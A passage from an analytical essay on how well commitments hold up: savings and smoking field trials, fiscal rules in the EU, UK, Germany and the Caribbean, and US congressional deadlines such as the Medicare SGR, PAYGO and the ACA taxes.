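Bad luck explains few of the dropouts. According to a later survey, emergencies such as illness or job loss affected about 2.8% of participants a week, whereas 31% of account holders stopped right after the opening deposit. Of the 79 who made a second deposit, 65% finished. Account holders were most likely to stop when the commitment first cost them something, as one would expect if present bias were the cause.

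John argues that many clients knew they needed a commitment but underestimated how strong it had to be. In the earlier example of a limit that costs 10 today and brings 15 next year, keeping to the limit feels like a loss of 1 to someone with a β of 0.6, so any penalty above 1 would be enough to hold them to it. If they wrongly expect their β to be 0.65, they foresee a loss of only 0.25 and might choose a penalty of 0.5. When the day comes, they give up anyway and pay the 0.5, which leaves them worse off than if they had signed no contract.

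People have a reason to choose small penalties, since an illness could force them to pay. In the trial, 80% of clients chose the minimum. Present-biased people who said they felt little temptation were more likely to sign up, and those who reported more temptation chose higher penalties if they signed. This fits the theory, but the evidence on penalties comes from only 109 clients, and temptation was measured with questions about imaginary restaurant vouchers.

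Both the locked account and the fixed-deposit account had escape clauses for emergencies such as serious illness or a death in the family. Ashraf and colleagues required proof, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. In the first six months of each trial, nobody used the clause. A clause that requires documents seems hard to abuse, but it may be too much trouble for someone with a real emergency and only a few dollars in the account.

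### Why some commitments lasted

John also compiled results from earlier trials, which vary widely. In one, by Burger and Lynham, people bet money on their own weight loss. In another, by Kaur and colleagues, data-entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target they had set themselves.

| Trial | Promise | Share who agreed | Share of those who followed through | Cost of giving up |
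|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Save More Tomorrow* | Save part of each pay rise | 78% | 80%, through the fourth rise | None |
| Choi and colleagues, 21 plans | Save more each year | Automatic | 43% on the first date, 29% on the third | None |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Leave savings untouched until a goal | 28% | 10% of those with a target sum, in one year | Savings stay locked |
| Giné and colleagues | Stop smoking | 11% | 34% | All deposits |
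| John | Make fixed deposits | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Burger and Lynham | Lose weight | Everyone studied had placed a bet | 20% | $143 on average |
| Kaur and colleagues | Meet a work target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

In the pay-rise plans, a worker who does nothing saves more, while a client who does nothing under John's contract defaults. That probably helps to explain why so many people stayed in Save More Tomorrow. But workers in the 21 plans would also have saved more by doing nothing, and most of them declined the first increase. One difference is that the Save More Tomorrow workers had agreed to the plan, whereas the others had only not objected, and some may not have noticed it until the increase was due. Choi and colleagues suggest that acceptance rates at Vanguard may be higher because the date of each increase is less conspicuous there. If so, laws that take effect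 by default on a set date may be harder to sustain, because the affected firms will notice the date.

People seem more likely to keep a commitment if leaving it costs them more as the burden grows. In the UK, the minimum pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then to 8%, and Choi and colleagues report no significant rise in opt-outs. Over the same period, the employer contribution that a worker would lose by opting out rose from 1% of income to 3%.

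The evidence from penalties is harder to interpret. Smokers who failed their test had an average of 277 pesos in their accounts, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, but people who were already failing had good reason to stop depositing. The dieters had $143 at stake, and 80% of them still lost their bets. The data-entry workers faced a stiff penalty and almost always met their targets, but they had set those targets cautiously, so this may partly be another case of a rule that was easy to keep.

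Small steps are a less convincing explanation. Save More Tomorrow raised saving by about 2.5% of pay at each rise, while the five firms with automatic increases used steps of 1%. But Save More Tomorrow took the money out of pay rises, so workers could save more without their take-home pay falling. A capability trigger would also take effect just as the restricted party gained something, a more powerful AI model. However, a developer that had promised to stop at that point would have to give up much of the gain, whereas the workers gave up only part of theirs.

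All these comparisons involve different people, countries and decades. John's experiment avoids that problem because the bank assigned people at random to two kinds of contract. Of those offered an account that only restricted withdrawals, on the same terms as the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, 42% accepted, compared with 27% of those offered an account with fixed deposits. By their goal dates, people offered fixed deposits had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, while those offered restricted withdrawals had saved 148 pesos more. The more demanding contract had a larger total effect even though fewer people accepted it and most of those who did defaulted.

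### Who enforces the promise

In the Philippine trials, a bank held the money and applied the rules, so a smoker who was about to fail could not postpone the test. Legislatures and companies can postpone the limits they set for themselves, so enforced contracts probably make commitments look more durable than most restrictions set for the future are. The US retirement plans are closer to the political case because workers could decline an increase without penalty. The resemblance is still loose, since a worker opts out in private while a legislature must assemble a majority and act in public.

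Companies also face competition that savers and smokers do not. A company that keeps a costly limit may lose customers to a competitor that drops its own, and none of these field trials includes that pressure. But organisations can assign staff to carry out a plan and can be accountable to courts or shareholders, unlike most people trying to lose weight. It isn't obvious whether these differences make organisations more or less likely than individuals to keep their commitments.

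The trials also do not entirely remove the problem that people use commitments to bind others. Giné and colleagues point out that a locked savings account can protect money from a spouse or relatives as well as from its owner. In John's trial, people who faced strong financial claims from others were somewhat more likely to accept the account that restricted withdrawals. The smoking contract is better evidence of self-control problems, because no relative would benefit if the smoker broke it.

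Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, came closer to the political problem with a laboratory game in which successive generations extract a shared resource, as a model of fossil fuels and climate change. Players extracted less when they could pay for a commitment device than when they couldn't. They also extracted less when the experimenters reduced uncertainty about where the climate threshold lay. But the rules of the game guaranteed that the device would work, while a real government has to find one its successors can't easily undo. The researchers suggest investing in ways that lock the economy into carbon-free energy. A later government would then have to abandon working power plants to reverse the policy, which is much harder than amending a target.

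## Compliance with fiscal rules across countries

A government that limits its own borrowing usually has no outside enforcer, so its record is a better guide than the savings and smoking trials to whether legislatures and companies will keep the limits they set for themselves. A *fiscal rule* is a lasting numerical limit on a government's budget, such as a ceiling on its debt, deficit or spending growth. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one. Some rules have a distant target date, but most apply every year from the start. Even these can be easy to meet until a recession cuts tax revenue.

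### What counts as keeping a fiscal rule

The simplest test is *numerical compliance*, which compares the actual debt or deficit with the limit. This often differs from *legal compliance*, which is whether the government obeyed the law. A government can legally exceed a limit if it has invoked an escape clause, if the law allows high debt as long as it is falling, or if the limit applies only from some future year. Alonso and colleagues give the Caribbean and British rules as examples of limits that bind only from a distant date.

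Compliance rates can change a great deal depending on how suspensions are counted. Suppose ten countries have deficit rules. In a bad year, eight of them exceed their limits, and six of those eight have suspended the rule. Compliance is 20% if suspensions are ignored, 80% if a suspended rule counts as kept, and 50% if only the four countries with a rule still in force are counted. Alonso and colleagues calculate compliance with and without an allowance for suspensions, and compare the results with the judgements of national authorities and IMF country teams.

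Researchers also have to decide which version of a limit to judge a government by. In *Sustaining Compliance with Fiscal Rules*, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2024) extend an Inter-American Development Bank dataset on 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries to 2023. If a government changes its limit mid-year, they apply the old limit to that year and the new one to later years. This prevents a government from avoiding a recorded breach by loosening its limit during the year, but a government that loosens it a year earlier can still have a perfect record.

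The IMF may drop a government from its fiscal rules database if the government loosens its limits too often. It counts a limit as a fiscal rule only if the limit binds for at least three years, and it removed Nigeria from the latest version of the database because Nigeria revised its targets so frequently.

### How often governments comply

In 2009–2019, about 60% of advanced economies failed to comply with their debt rules and about 20% exceeded their deficit limits, according to Alonso and colleagues. Among emerging and developing economies, the figure was about 40% for both. An IMF blog post summarising their work gives the same percentages but for 2014–2019. Advanced economies did worse on debt partly because very low interest rates made borrowing cheap, and partly because many of their debt limits are medium-term targets, which a country can exceed for years without breaking the law.

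In 2020, more than 80% of countries with deficit rules exceeded their limits, and many remained over them after the pandemic emergency passed. Five years after the pandemic began, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones were still over, by a median of 2.0–2.5% of GDP. The IMF expected about half of the countries that were over in 2024 to remain over until at least 2027.

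Regional databases show similar results. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, keeps data on numerical compliance with the EU's four main budget rules, starting in 1998. Average compliance up to 2021 was slightly above 50%. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy and Greece complied a third of the time or less.

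European governments also seem to pay attention to how officials apply a rule. After a reform in 2011, the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from two of its rules, and the average deviation among countries that missed them converged on roughly that amount. Governments seem to have treated the tolerance as the real limit, so they were still responding to the rule, even though a strict count would record only failures.

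Compliance in the Latin American data averaged 68% over 2000–2023. It was highest in 2022, mostly because of inflation and the economic recovery rather than restraint. Many spending limits rise with inflation, which was higher than forecast, and the recovery raised GDP, which lowered debt and deficits as a share of GDP. Compliance fell again in 2023. Many governments with debt rules had targets that required only a gradual decline, so they could comply while their debt remained very high.

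The 68% compliance rate includes compliance with limits that had been loosened, so it does not show how many of the original limits survived. Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia find that 71% of the deficit rules and 67% of the debt rules raised their limits at some point in the period. They link part of the recovery in compliance after crises to these looser limits, which are easier to meet. Rules on the *structural balance*, the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle, mostly kept their targets or tightened them.

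Worldwide, more than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024. Alonso and colleagues add that "among the sample, nearly half of the countries loosened their targets". If the sample is all countries with rules, nearly half of them loosened their targets. If it is only the countries that changed their rules, the share is about a third of all countries with rules. Some of the other changes made the rules stricter or broader. Chile and Colombia added debt rules, and the Dominican Republic passed its first fiscal responsibility law.

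### Whether better rules are kept more often

Alonso and colleagues score each country's rules on an index covering their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility. In advanced economies, each extra point on the index is associated with a deficit that is lower, relative to the limit, by about 0.5% of GDP. In emerging and developing economies, the relationship is weaker and not statistically significant. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules Foster Stability as Spending Pressures Grow* (2025) also reports smaller deficits and better compliance in countries with more independent *fiscal councils*, public watchdogs that check a government's forecasts and budgets.

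Governments with stronger rules may borrow less for reasons other than the rules. Voters who dislike debt may elect frugal governments and also support strict rules. In 2001, 85% of Swiss voters approved their country's debt brake, and they would probably have punished a spendthrift government without it. Low deficits can also lead to strict rules, because they make such rules easier to adopt. The trend over time is another reason for caution. The average strength of rules has risen in every income group, but *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) finds that the added flexibility has not improved compliance.

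The wider literature is mixed. Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, cite a survey in which rules generally go with better budget balances and lower debt. They also cite a 2020 study by Caselli and Reynaud that found no significant effect overall, but some evidence that strong, well-designed rules help. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter reached similar conclusions in a meta-analysis of 30 studies. The apparent effect of rules was weaker in studies that tried to separate causation from correlation.

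The best evidence on a single design feature of fiscal rules concerns correction mechanisms, which specify what a government must do after it breaches or nears a limit. Acalin and colleagues compared six countries that had adopted them, including Poland, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic, each with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the change. A year after adoption, the extra interest that investors demanded on the six countries' debt was about 0.75 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. This comparison is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it measures investors' expectations rather than compliance. Costa Rica exempted some spending from its rule even though it had a correction mechanism.

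A rule could also restrain a government that does not always comply with it. In *National numerical fiscal rules: Not complied with, but still effective?* (2015), Reuter studied 23 fiscal rules in 11 EU countries. Governments complied only about half the time, but their budgets tended to move towards the limit after they introduced a rule. The Philippine smoking contracts followed the same pattern.

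The IMF data offer limited support for this idea. Alonso and colleagues estimate that when a country is over its deficit limit, 58% of the gap between the deficit and the deficit's usual level remains a year later, compared with 79% when the country is within the limit. Rules that had some effect would produce this faster correction above the limit, but so would recessions, which push countries over their limits and then end. For debt above the limit, 87% of the gap remains after a year and, at that rate, about a quarter after ten years. The usual level in these estimates is each country's own average, which may itself be over the limit.

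### A deadline that stays fourteen years away

The Caribbean debt target has remained in force for decades without binding. The Monetary Council moved the deadline in 2006, 2015 and 2021, each time to a date 14 or 15 years away. The finance ministers who approved each new deadline could expect to be out of office by then, and the turnover theory predicts that a limit is easy to accept under those conditions.

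Timothy Antoine, governor of the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, justified the last extension by calling the pandemic a "one in 100 year event", according to Antigua News Room's *Some ECCU Member States Not on Track to Meet 60% Debt Target*. He noted that members had since faced inflation, hurricanes and volcanic eruptions in St Vincent. But a 14-year plan that depends on avoiding disasters is not very realistic in a region with frequent hurricanes.

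The central bank's latest debt figures are less favourable than the IMF's. *ECCB Welcomes IMF Report on ECCU Countries* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) reports that the bank put debt at 79% of GDP at the end of 2025, down from 88.2% in 2020, and admitted that progress was slower than it had expected. If debt stays near 75% of GDP through 2030, as the IMF expects, the union will then have to cut it by about three percentage points of GDP a year to reach 60% on time.

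Debt is rising in some member countries. In St Vincent and the Grenadines it has risen by 45 percentage points of GDP since 2019, according to the IMF (2026), and the budget that the new government passed in February 2026 has a deficit of 19% of GDP. IMF staff want the union to adopt national budget rules with independent oversight committees, which would give governments rules to comply with before 2035. As of 2026 the deadline is still 2035, though the Caribbean Times now gives 2030 as the original deadline.

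### British targets that move with the calendar

The Caribbean ministers had to vote to postpone their deadline, but some British rules have had deadlines that were extended automatically. In 2010 George Osborne, then chancellor, promised to balance day-to-day spending, after adjusting for the economic cycle, by the end of a five-year forecast period that rolled forward each year. A government can comply with such a rule every year by planning to balance the budget in the future, even if it never does so.

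This encourages governments to plan tax rises for later years and then cancel them. UK fuel duty is the clearest case. For more than a decade from 2011, official forecasts followed stated government policy and assumed that the duty would rise with inflation, but chancellors repeatedly cancelled the rise when it was due.

Targets with fixed dates did not do much better. Osborne also promised that debt would be falling as a share of GDP by 2015–16, but replaced that target before the date arrived. In 2015 he adopted a rule requiring an overall surplus by 2019–20, then gave it up in 2016 after the vote to leave the EU. In 2022 a later chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, changed a rolling target so that debt had to be falling in the fifth year of the forecast instead of the third.

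In October 2024 Rachel Reeves combined a fixed target date with a rolling one. The day-to-day budget must balance in 2029–30 until that becomes the third year of the forecast, in 2026–27. From 2027–28 the target year moves forward each year so that it is always three years ahead.

But even a distant target can have painful effects today. In March 2025 Britain's official forecaster found that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was on course to miss her target by about £4 billion, and the government responded with cuts to planned disability and other benefits. It dropped the most contentious cuts in July after a rebellion by its own MPs, and in November it announced tax rises, with much of the money due towards the end of the decade. The rule clearly bound, since the government took unpopular decisions to meet it. But it affected plans for 2029 more than borrowing in 2025, and a later government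 can change those plans.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany protected its limit more strongly. In 2009 it wrote a *debt brake* into its constitution, which parliament can amend only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. From 2016 the federal government could run a structural deficit of at most 0.35% of GDP, after a transition that began in 2011. From 2020 the states could run no structural deficit.

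The federal limit took effect on schedule, and the government ran no deficit for several years before the pandemic. Tax revenue was growing strongly and interest rates were very low, so those years are weak evidence of whether the limit would hold when it was harder to meet. The states' limit began in January 2020, and within months states used their own emergency exceptions because of the pandemic.

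Germany's parliament suspended the debt brake's limit on federal borrowing for 2020, 2021 and 2022 under the brake's emergency clause. The government then tried to transfer €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority to a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck this down, ruling that emergency borrowing had to be connected to the emergency. The ruling left a gap in the budget, so parliament retroactively declared an emergency for 2023. The limit applied again in 2024, when a dispute over another suspension helped bring down the governing coalition.

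In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the debt brake. The amendment exempted defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP, allowed the states a combined structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP, and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate spending outside the limit. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the brake. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment after the election because parties that might have blocked it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

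I would class this as dilution, though part of it looks like a justified revision. Doubts about American military support for Europe had grown sharply in the preceding weeks, which was new information about how much Germany needed to spend on defence. The infrastructure fund is harder to justify in this way, because economists had been complaining about Germany's roads and railways for years. The states' limit had the longest lead time, almost eleven years, and lasted just over five years in its original form.

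The constitutional lock forced the coalition to argue about priorities, gave the court grounds to stop the €60 billion transfer, and meant that Merz needed votes from the Greens, who negotiated for climate spending in return. But it could not keep the limit in place once enough of the main parties wanted to spend more. In 2025 the new government appointed a commission to propose a broader reform.

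### What happened to suspended rules

From 2010 to 2019, an average of fewer than two countries a year had an active escape clause. The number rose to 52 in 2020, then fell to 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Most of the suspensions ended, but they lasted much longer than the clauses seemed to allow. Among clauses that specify a duration, the average in 2024 was 1.7 years. Acalin and colleagues find that suspensions often continued for three or four years after the shock had subsided.

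These countries did not all decide independently. The EU's escape clause covered 27 countries at once, so its end probably explains most of the fall between 2023 and 2024. If those 27 suspensions count as one decision, the evidence that governments return to their rules is much weaker.

An escape clause does not always stop a government from changing its fiscal limit. Valencia and Ulloa-Suarez (2022), in *Numerical Compliance with Fiscal Rules in Latin America and the Caribbean*, report that 12 of the 14 countries in their data had escape clauses. During the pandemic, four countries suspended their rules and six changed the numerical targets. Since only two countries lacked an escape clause, at least four of the six that changed their targets had one.

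The EU activated the escape clause in its fiscal rules in March 2020 and extended it through 2023, later citing the war in Ukraine. The limits stayed at 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt, but in 2024 the EU changed what countries over the limits have to do. Previously, a country had to reduce its debt above the 60% limit by about a twentieth each year. For a country with debt at 135% of GDP, that meant a cut of 3.75 percentage points a year. Under the new rules, the same country negotiates a spending path over four or seven years, and its debt must fall by an average of at least one percentage point a year.

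The EU's new debt rule appears much weaker than the old one, but hardly any highly indebted country had followed the old one, and the EU had never fined a government for an excessive deficit. In 2016 it found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but set their fines at zero. A milder rule that officials are willing to apply could restrain borrowing more than a strict one that they ignore. In July 2024 the EU opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. A year later it allowed 15 countries to exceed their spending paths to pay for defence, but limited the extra spending and set the exemption to end in 2028.

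The West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency, also suspended its budget rules in April 2020. The rules belonged to a Convergence Pact, which expired during the suspension. Alonso and colleagues report that the union had not formally reinstated them as of late 2025. Its deficit limit of 3% of GDP is still used as a target, but no regional pact is in force.

The difference between the two unions may be due more to the laws behind their rules than to their escape clauses. The EU's limits are in its treaties and have no expiry date, so they would have applied again after the suspension even if governments had failed to agree on a reform. The West African pact had expired, so governments had to agree on a new one to bring the rules back.

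## Scheduled cuts, postponed bans and sunset clauses in the US Congress

The US Congress sets some limits to start on a future date and others to expire on one, and it often returns to the same deadline year after year. Its record can therefore help show how much the legal default matters. A simple hypothesis is that whatever is in force when the deadline arrives tends to continue. If so, we would expect Congress to cancel cuts and taxes that haven't started and renew laws that are about to expire.

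### Seventeen rescues for doctors' fees

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors from a national list of fees. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) to stop this spending from outgrowing the economy. Officials set a yearly spending target that rose with GDP per person, among other things. Fees then rose with doctors' costs, adjusted by

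0.75 × (T − A)/A + 0.33 × (ΣT − ΣA)/(A(1 + g))

where T and A are the target and actual spending in the latest year, ΣT and ΣA are their running totals since 1996, and g is the target's growth rate for the coming year. Suppose spending is $102 billion against a target of $100 billion, the accumulated overshoot is $10 billion and g is 4%. The adjustment is about −4.6%, which turns a 2.5% rise into a cut of about 2%. Because of the running totals, paying doctors more than the formula allowed in one year made the next year's cut bigger.

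Medicare cut physician fees by 4.8% in 2002, and no later cut lasted. *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that overrode the SGR formula for updating fees. Some of these "doc fixes" lasted only a month. From late 2006, Congress wrote each one so that when it expired, fees would fall to where they would have been without it. The cut scheduled for January 2012 was 27.4%.

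Congress missed its deadline to postpone the scheduled cuts in Medicare fees three times in 2010, so the cuts were briefly law. But Medicare can't pay an electronic claim until about two weeks after receiving it, so the first two lapses ended before the cuts affected many payments. The third lasted most of June, and Congress restored the fees retroactively.

The formula was flawed because it set one target for all doctors, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests faced the same cut as one who ordered more. Congress's own Medicare advisers recommended repeal in 2001. But official budget forecasts assumed that the cuts would happen, which made repeal look expensive. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of freezing fees for ten years at $273.3 billion in July 2012, then at $138 billion in February 2013, after several years of slow growth in medical spending. In 2014 the House voted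 to pay for repeal by delaying for five years another scheduled restriction, the penalty for not having health insurance.

That bill went no further, but Congress repealed the formula in a law that President Obama signed on April 16, 2015 (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*). The repeal averted a 21% cut.

Congress let one cut to doctors' Medicare fees take effect, in 2002, then delayed further cuts 17 times before repealing the formula behind them. Fees still grew slowly. Compounded, the 2002 cut and the increases that Congress allowed afterwards left fees in early 2015 only about 4% above their 2001 level, while consumer prices rose by about a third. Brookings' *A Primer on Medicare Physician Payment Reform and the SGR* attributes part of this slow growth to the need to find savings to pay for each delay.

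### Deficit targets with a threat attached

In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required the federal deficit to fall from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. (A US fiscal year begins the previous October.) If the forecast deficit was too far over the target, the president had to order a *sequester*, an automatic cut to all programmes except protected ones such as Social Security. The Act's sponsors hoped the threat would force a compromise. "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester," Senator Phil Gramm later testified, as quoted in CRS's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

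In 1987 Congress postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The new deficit target fell by only $8 billion for fiscal 1989, whose budget Congress would write during the 1988 election campaign, and then by $36 billion a year from 1990 to 1992. The government could also easily make the deficit look smaller by selling assets or shifting the date of a payment, because under the original law officials measured the deficit from a single August forecast.

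According to Keith's *Budget Sequesters* (2004), three sequesters began under the deficit targets. The first, an $11.7 billion cut in 1986, went ahead in full. A $20 billion cut for 1988 lasted two months before a budget deal replaced it, and Congress reduced the 1990 cut from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. Deficits in those three years still exceeded the targets by an average of about $60 billion.

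The deficit target for fiscal 1991 was $64 billion, and the forecast deficit was $147.3 billion. Meeting the target would have meant cutting unprotected programmes, including defence, by about a third, soon after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The fixed targets failed as limits on the deficit because Congress dropped them, but the threat of a sequester had helped to produce the largest concession of the episode.

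In their place Congress adopted annual spending caps and a pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rule, which required it to offset new tax cuts or benefits with savings elsewhere. These limits were milder because they protected savings Congress had already made. They mostly held until the budget reached a surplus in the late 1990s, when Congress began passing laws to get around them. In December 2002, after deficits had returned, it cancelled the remaining PAYGO enforcement.

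### Cuts that started in 2013

In 2011 Congress again used the threat of automatic cuts. The Budget Control Act imposed caps until 2021 on *discretionary* spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. It also created a committee to find further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in further savings, automatic cuts would start in January 2013.

The committee failed to agree, and Congress delayed the cuts by only two months. In March 2013 Obama cancelled $85 billion of funding. Few lawmakers defended these cuts, but Democrats wanted to replace some of them with tax rises and Republicans refused. In April the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, and flights ran late. Within days, Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the delays.

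The cuts to later years lowered the caps, which Congress raised in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The figures below, in billions of dollars, combine data from Gullo's *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019) and CRS's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Original cap | Cap after automatic cuts | Final cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 967 | 1,012 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 995 | 1,014 |
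| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,017 | 1,067 |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,091 | 1,244 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,118 | 1,288 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,145 | 1,299 |

The automatic cuts left the final caps $227 billion below the original ones over the first four years. Congress then more than reversed the cuts, leaving the final caps about $259 billion above the original ones over the last four years.

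Congress also bypassed the caps by paying for some of the military's regular activities with money labelled as war funding, which did not count towards them. Gullo, testifying for CBO, estimated that this came to about $50 billion a year. Even so, discretionary spending fell by almost 17% after inflation between 2011 and 2018. Much of that fall came from the withdrawal from Iraq and the end of stimulus spending after the financial crisis, both of which would have happened without the caps.

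A separate set of automatic cuts, to Medicare and other benefit programmes, has lasted much longer. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress kept extending them to offset nearer-term costs. In early 2014, it reversed a cut to military pensions and extended the automatic cuts from 2023 to 2024. The end date is now 2031, or 2032 for Medicare payments, according to CRS's *Medicare and Budget Sequestration*. Medicare has applied its 2% cut since 2013, apart from a suspension during the pandemic and a few months at half the rate, even though promising cuts a decade away in return for money today is what a present-biased legislature would do.

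### A penalty that no president has imposed

Congress revived PAYGO in 2010. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now keeps a running scorecard of laws that change taxes or benefit programmes. A law that adds $40 billion to deficits over ten years, for instance, adds $4 billion to each year of the ten-year scorecard. If there is a net cost on the scorecard for the year when Congress finishes its session, the president must order a sequester.

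No spending cut under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act has ever taken effect. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 that kept some or all of their own effects off the scorecards, and five that erased existing balances. In all, Congress removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

The largest cancellation of scheduled cuts followed the tax cuts of July 2025. CBO (2025) estimated that the tax cuts would trigger $415 billion of spending cuts in fiscal 2026 unless Congress intervened. In November Congress set the balance that would have triggered them to zero. It did so in the law that ended a 43-day government shutdown, so lawmakers who wanted the spending cuts would have had to prolong the shutdown to keep them. In January OMB (2026) reported that no sequester was necessary.

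PAYGO may still have some effect before a bill reaches a vote. CRFB, which campaigns for lower deficits, says in *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* that the law has kept many bills that would add to the deficit from being considered. That effect is harder to quantify than the waivers.

### Seven health taxes from one law

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health reform, contained several taxes and fees with different start dates. The same lawmakers adopted them together, so they form a small cohort. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxes and Fees Enacted as Part of the Affordable Care Act* (2018) describes seven of them.

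| Tax or fee | Start date in the law | What happened by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor tanning tax | 2010 | Started on time and stayed |
| Drugmakers' fee | 2011 | Started on time and stayed |
| Payroll surtax on high earners | 2013 | Started on time and stayed |
| Investment tax on high earners | 2013 | Started on time and stayed |
| Medical device tax | 2013 | Applied for three years, suspended, then repealed |
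| Health insurers' fee | 2014 | Applied, suspended twice, then repealed |
| "Cadillac" tax on costly health plans | 2018 | Delayed twice, then repealed |

Everything with a lead time of four years or less started on schedule, but the Cadillac tax, which had a lead time of eight years, never took effect. It would have taxed the cost of an employer's health plan above a threshold at 40%. CRS's *Excise Tax on High-Cost Employer-Sponsored Health Coverage* (2016) estimated that threshold at about $10,800 for single coverage in 2020. Many economists liked the tax because it would discourage employers from paying workers in generous insurance instead of wages, but employers and unions hated it.

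In December 2015 Congress delayed the start of the tax on high-value employer health plans to 2020. In January 2018 it delayed the start again, to 2022, which cost $14.8 billion in revenue. The House voted 419–6 in July 2019 to repeal the tax, at an estimated cost of $197 billion, according to the American Hospital Association's *House votes to repeal tax on high-value employer-based health plans* (2019). President Trump signed the repeal that December (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). Each of the three changes came about two years before the tax was due to start, perhaps because employers have to plan their benefits in advance.

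Lead time can't be the whole explanation, because two of the taxes that started on time did not last. Device makers and insurers kept lobbying after they began to pay. (Drugmakers did not get rid of their fee, though they are hardly short of lobbyists.)

### A ban without enforcement

Congress can set the date a restriction takes effect, but it depends on the executive to enforce it. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's US business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face fines of up to $5,000 per user, which for about 170 million US users could in theory total $850 billion.

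The deadline for TikTok's sale was January 19, 2025, Biden's last full day in office. The president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying that a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline in the US for part of a weekend, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores.

On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although there was no sale to certify. The attorney general assured companies that they would not face penalties, and TikTok returned to the app stores in February. Trump issued more orders in April, June and September. This fits the turnover theory, although Trump himself had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, before he came to see it as a source of young voters. Congress, which had passed the law with large majorities in both parties, did little to defend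 it.

The law eventually had some effect. On January 22, 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that transferred the US app to a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. ByteDance also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which critics say breaks the law's ban on cooperating over the algorithm. The restriction went unenforced for a year and was then arguably diluted, but ByteDance is unlikely to have given up control without it, because a later president could have tried to collect the fines.

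### Temporary benefits

A sunset clause on a tax cut is also a scheduled tax rise. The 2001 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2010, mainly because Senate rules made it much harder to pass cuts that would raise deficits beyond the ten-year budget period. In 2010 Congress extended them for two years. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent, but let income tax rates rise for individuals earning more than $400,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress kept $3.94 trillion in ten-year costs from that law off the PAYGO scorecard. The 2017 tax law also set most of its cuts for individuals to expire, this time at the end of 2025, and Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025.

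Smaller tax breaks can survive for decades in this way. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, renewed it some 16 times, and made it permanent in 2015. It often let the credit expire and then restored it retroactively, leaving only one gap, of a year from mid-1995. Counting each renewal separately exaggerates the evidence for inertia, because the renewals are closer to one long case than to 16 separate ones, with much the same lobbyists and arguments involved in each vote.

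Other benefits lapsed, including popular ones. A payroll tax cut that benefited about 160 million workers ended after 2012. The larger child tax credit of 2021 lasted one year. Extra health insurance subsidies expired at the end of 2025, even though Democrats had forced the 43-day shutdown to try to save them. The many people who lost money were mostly unorganised, whereas the companies that claimed the research credit employed people to track its expiry date.

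### Temporary restrictions and surveillance powers

Temporary restrictions are a harder test, because opponents need only block renewal. The 1994 assault weapons ban lapsed on September 13, 2004. That March, the Senate had voted 52–47 to add a ten-year extension to a bill protecting gunmakers from lawsuits, but then defeated the whole bill, 90–8, after its original backers turned against it. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but none reached him.

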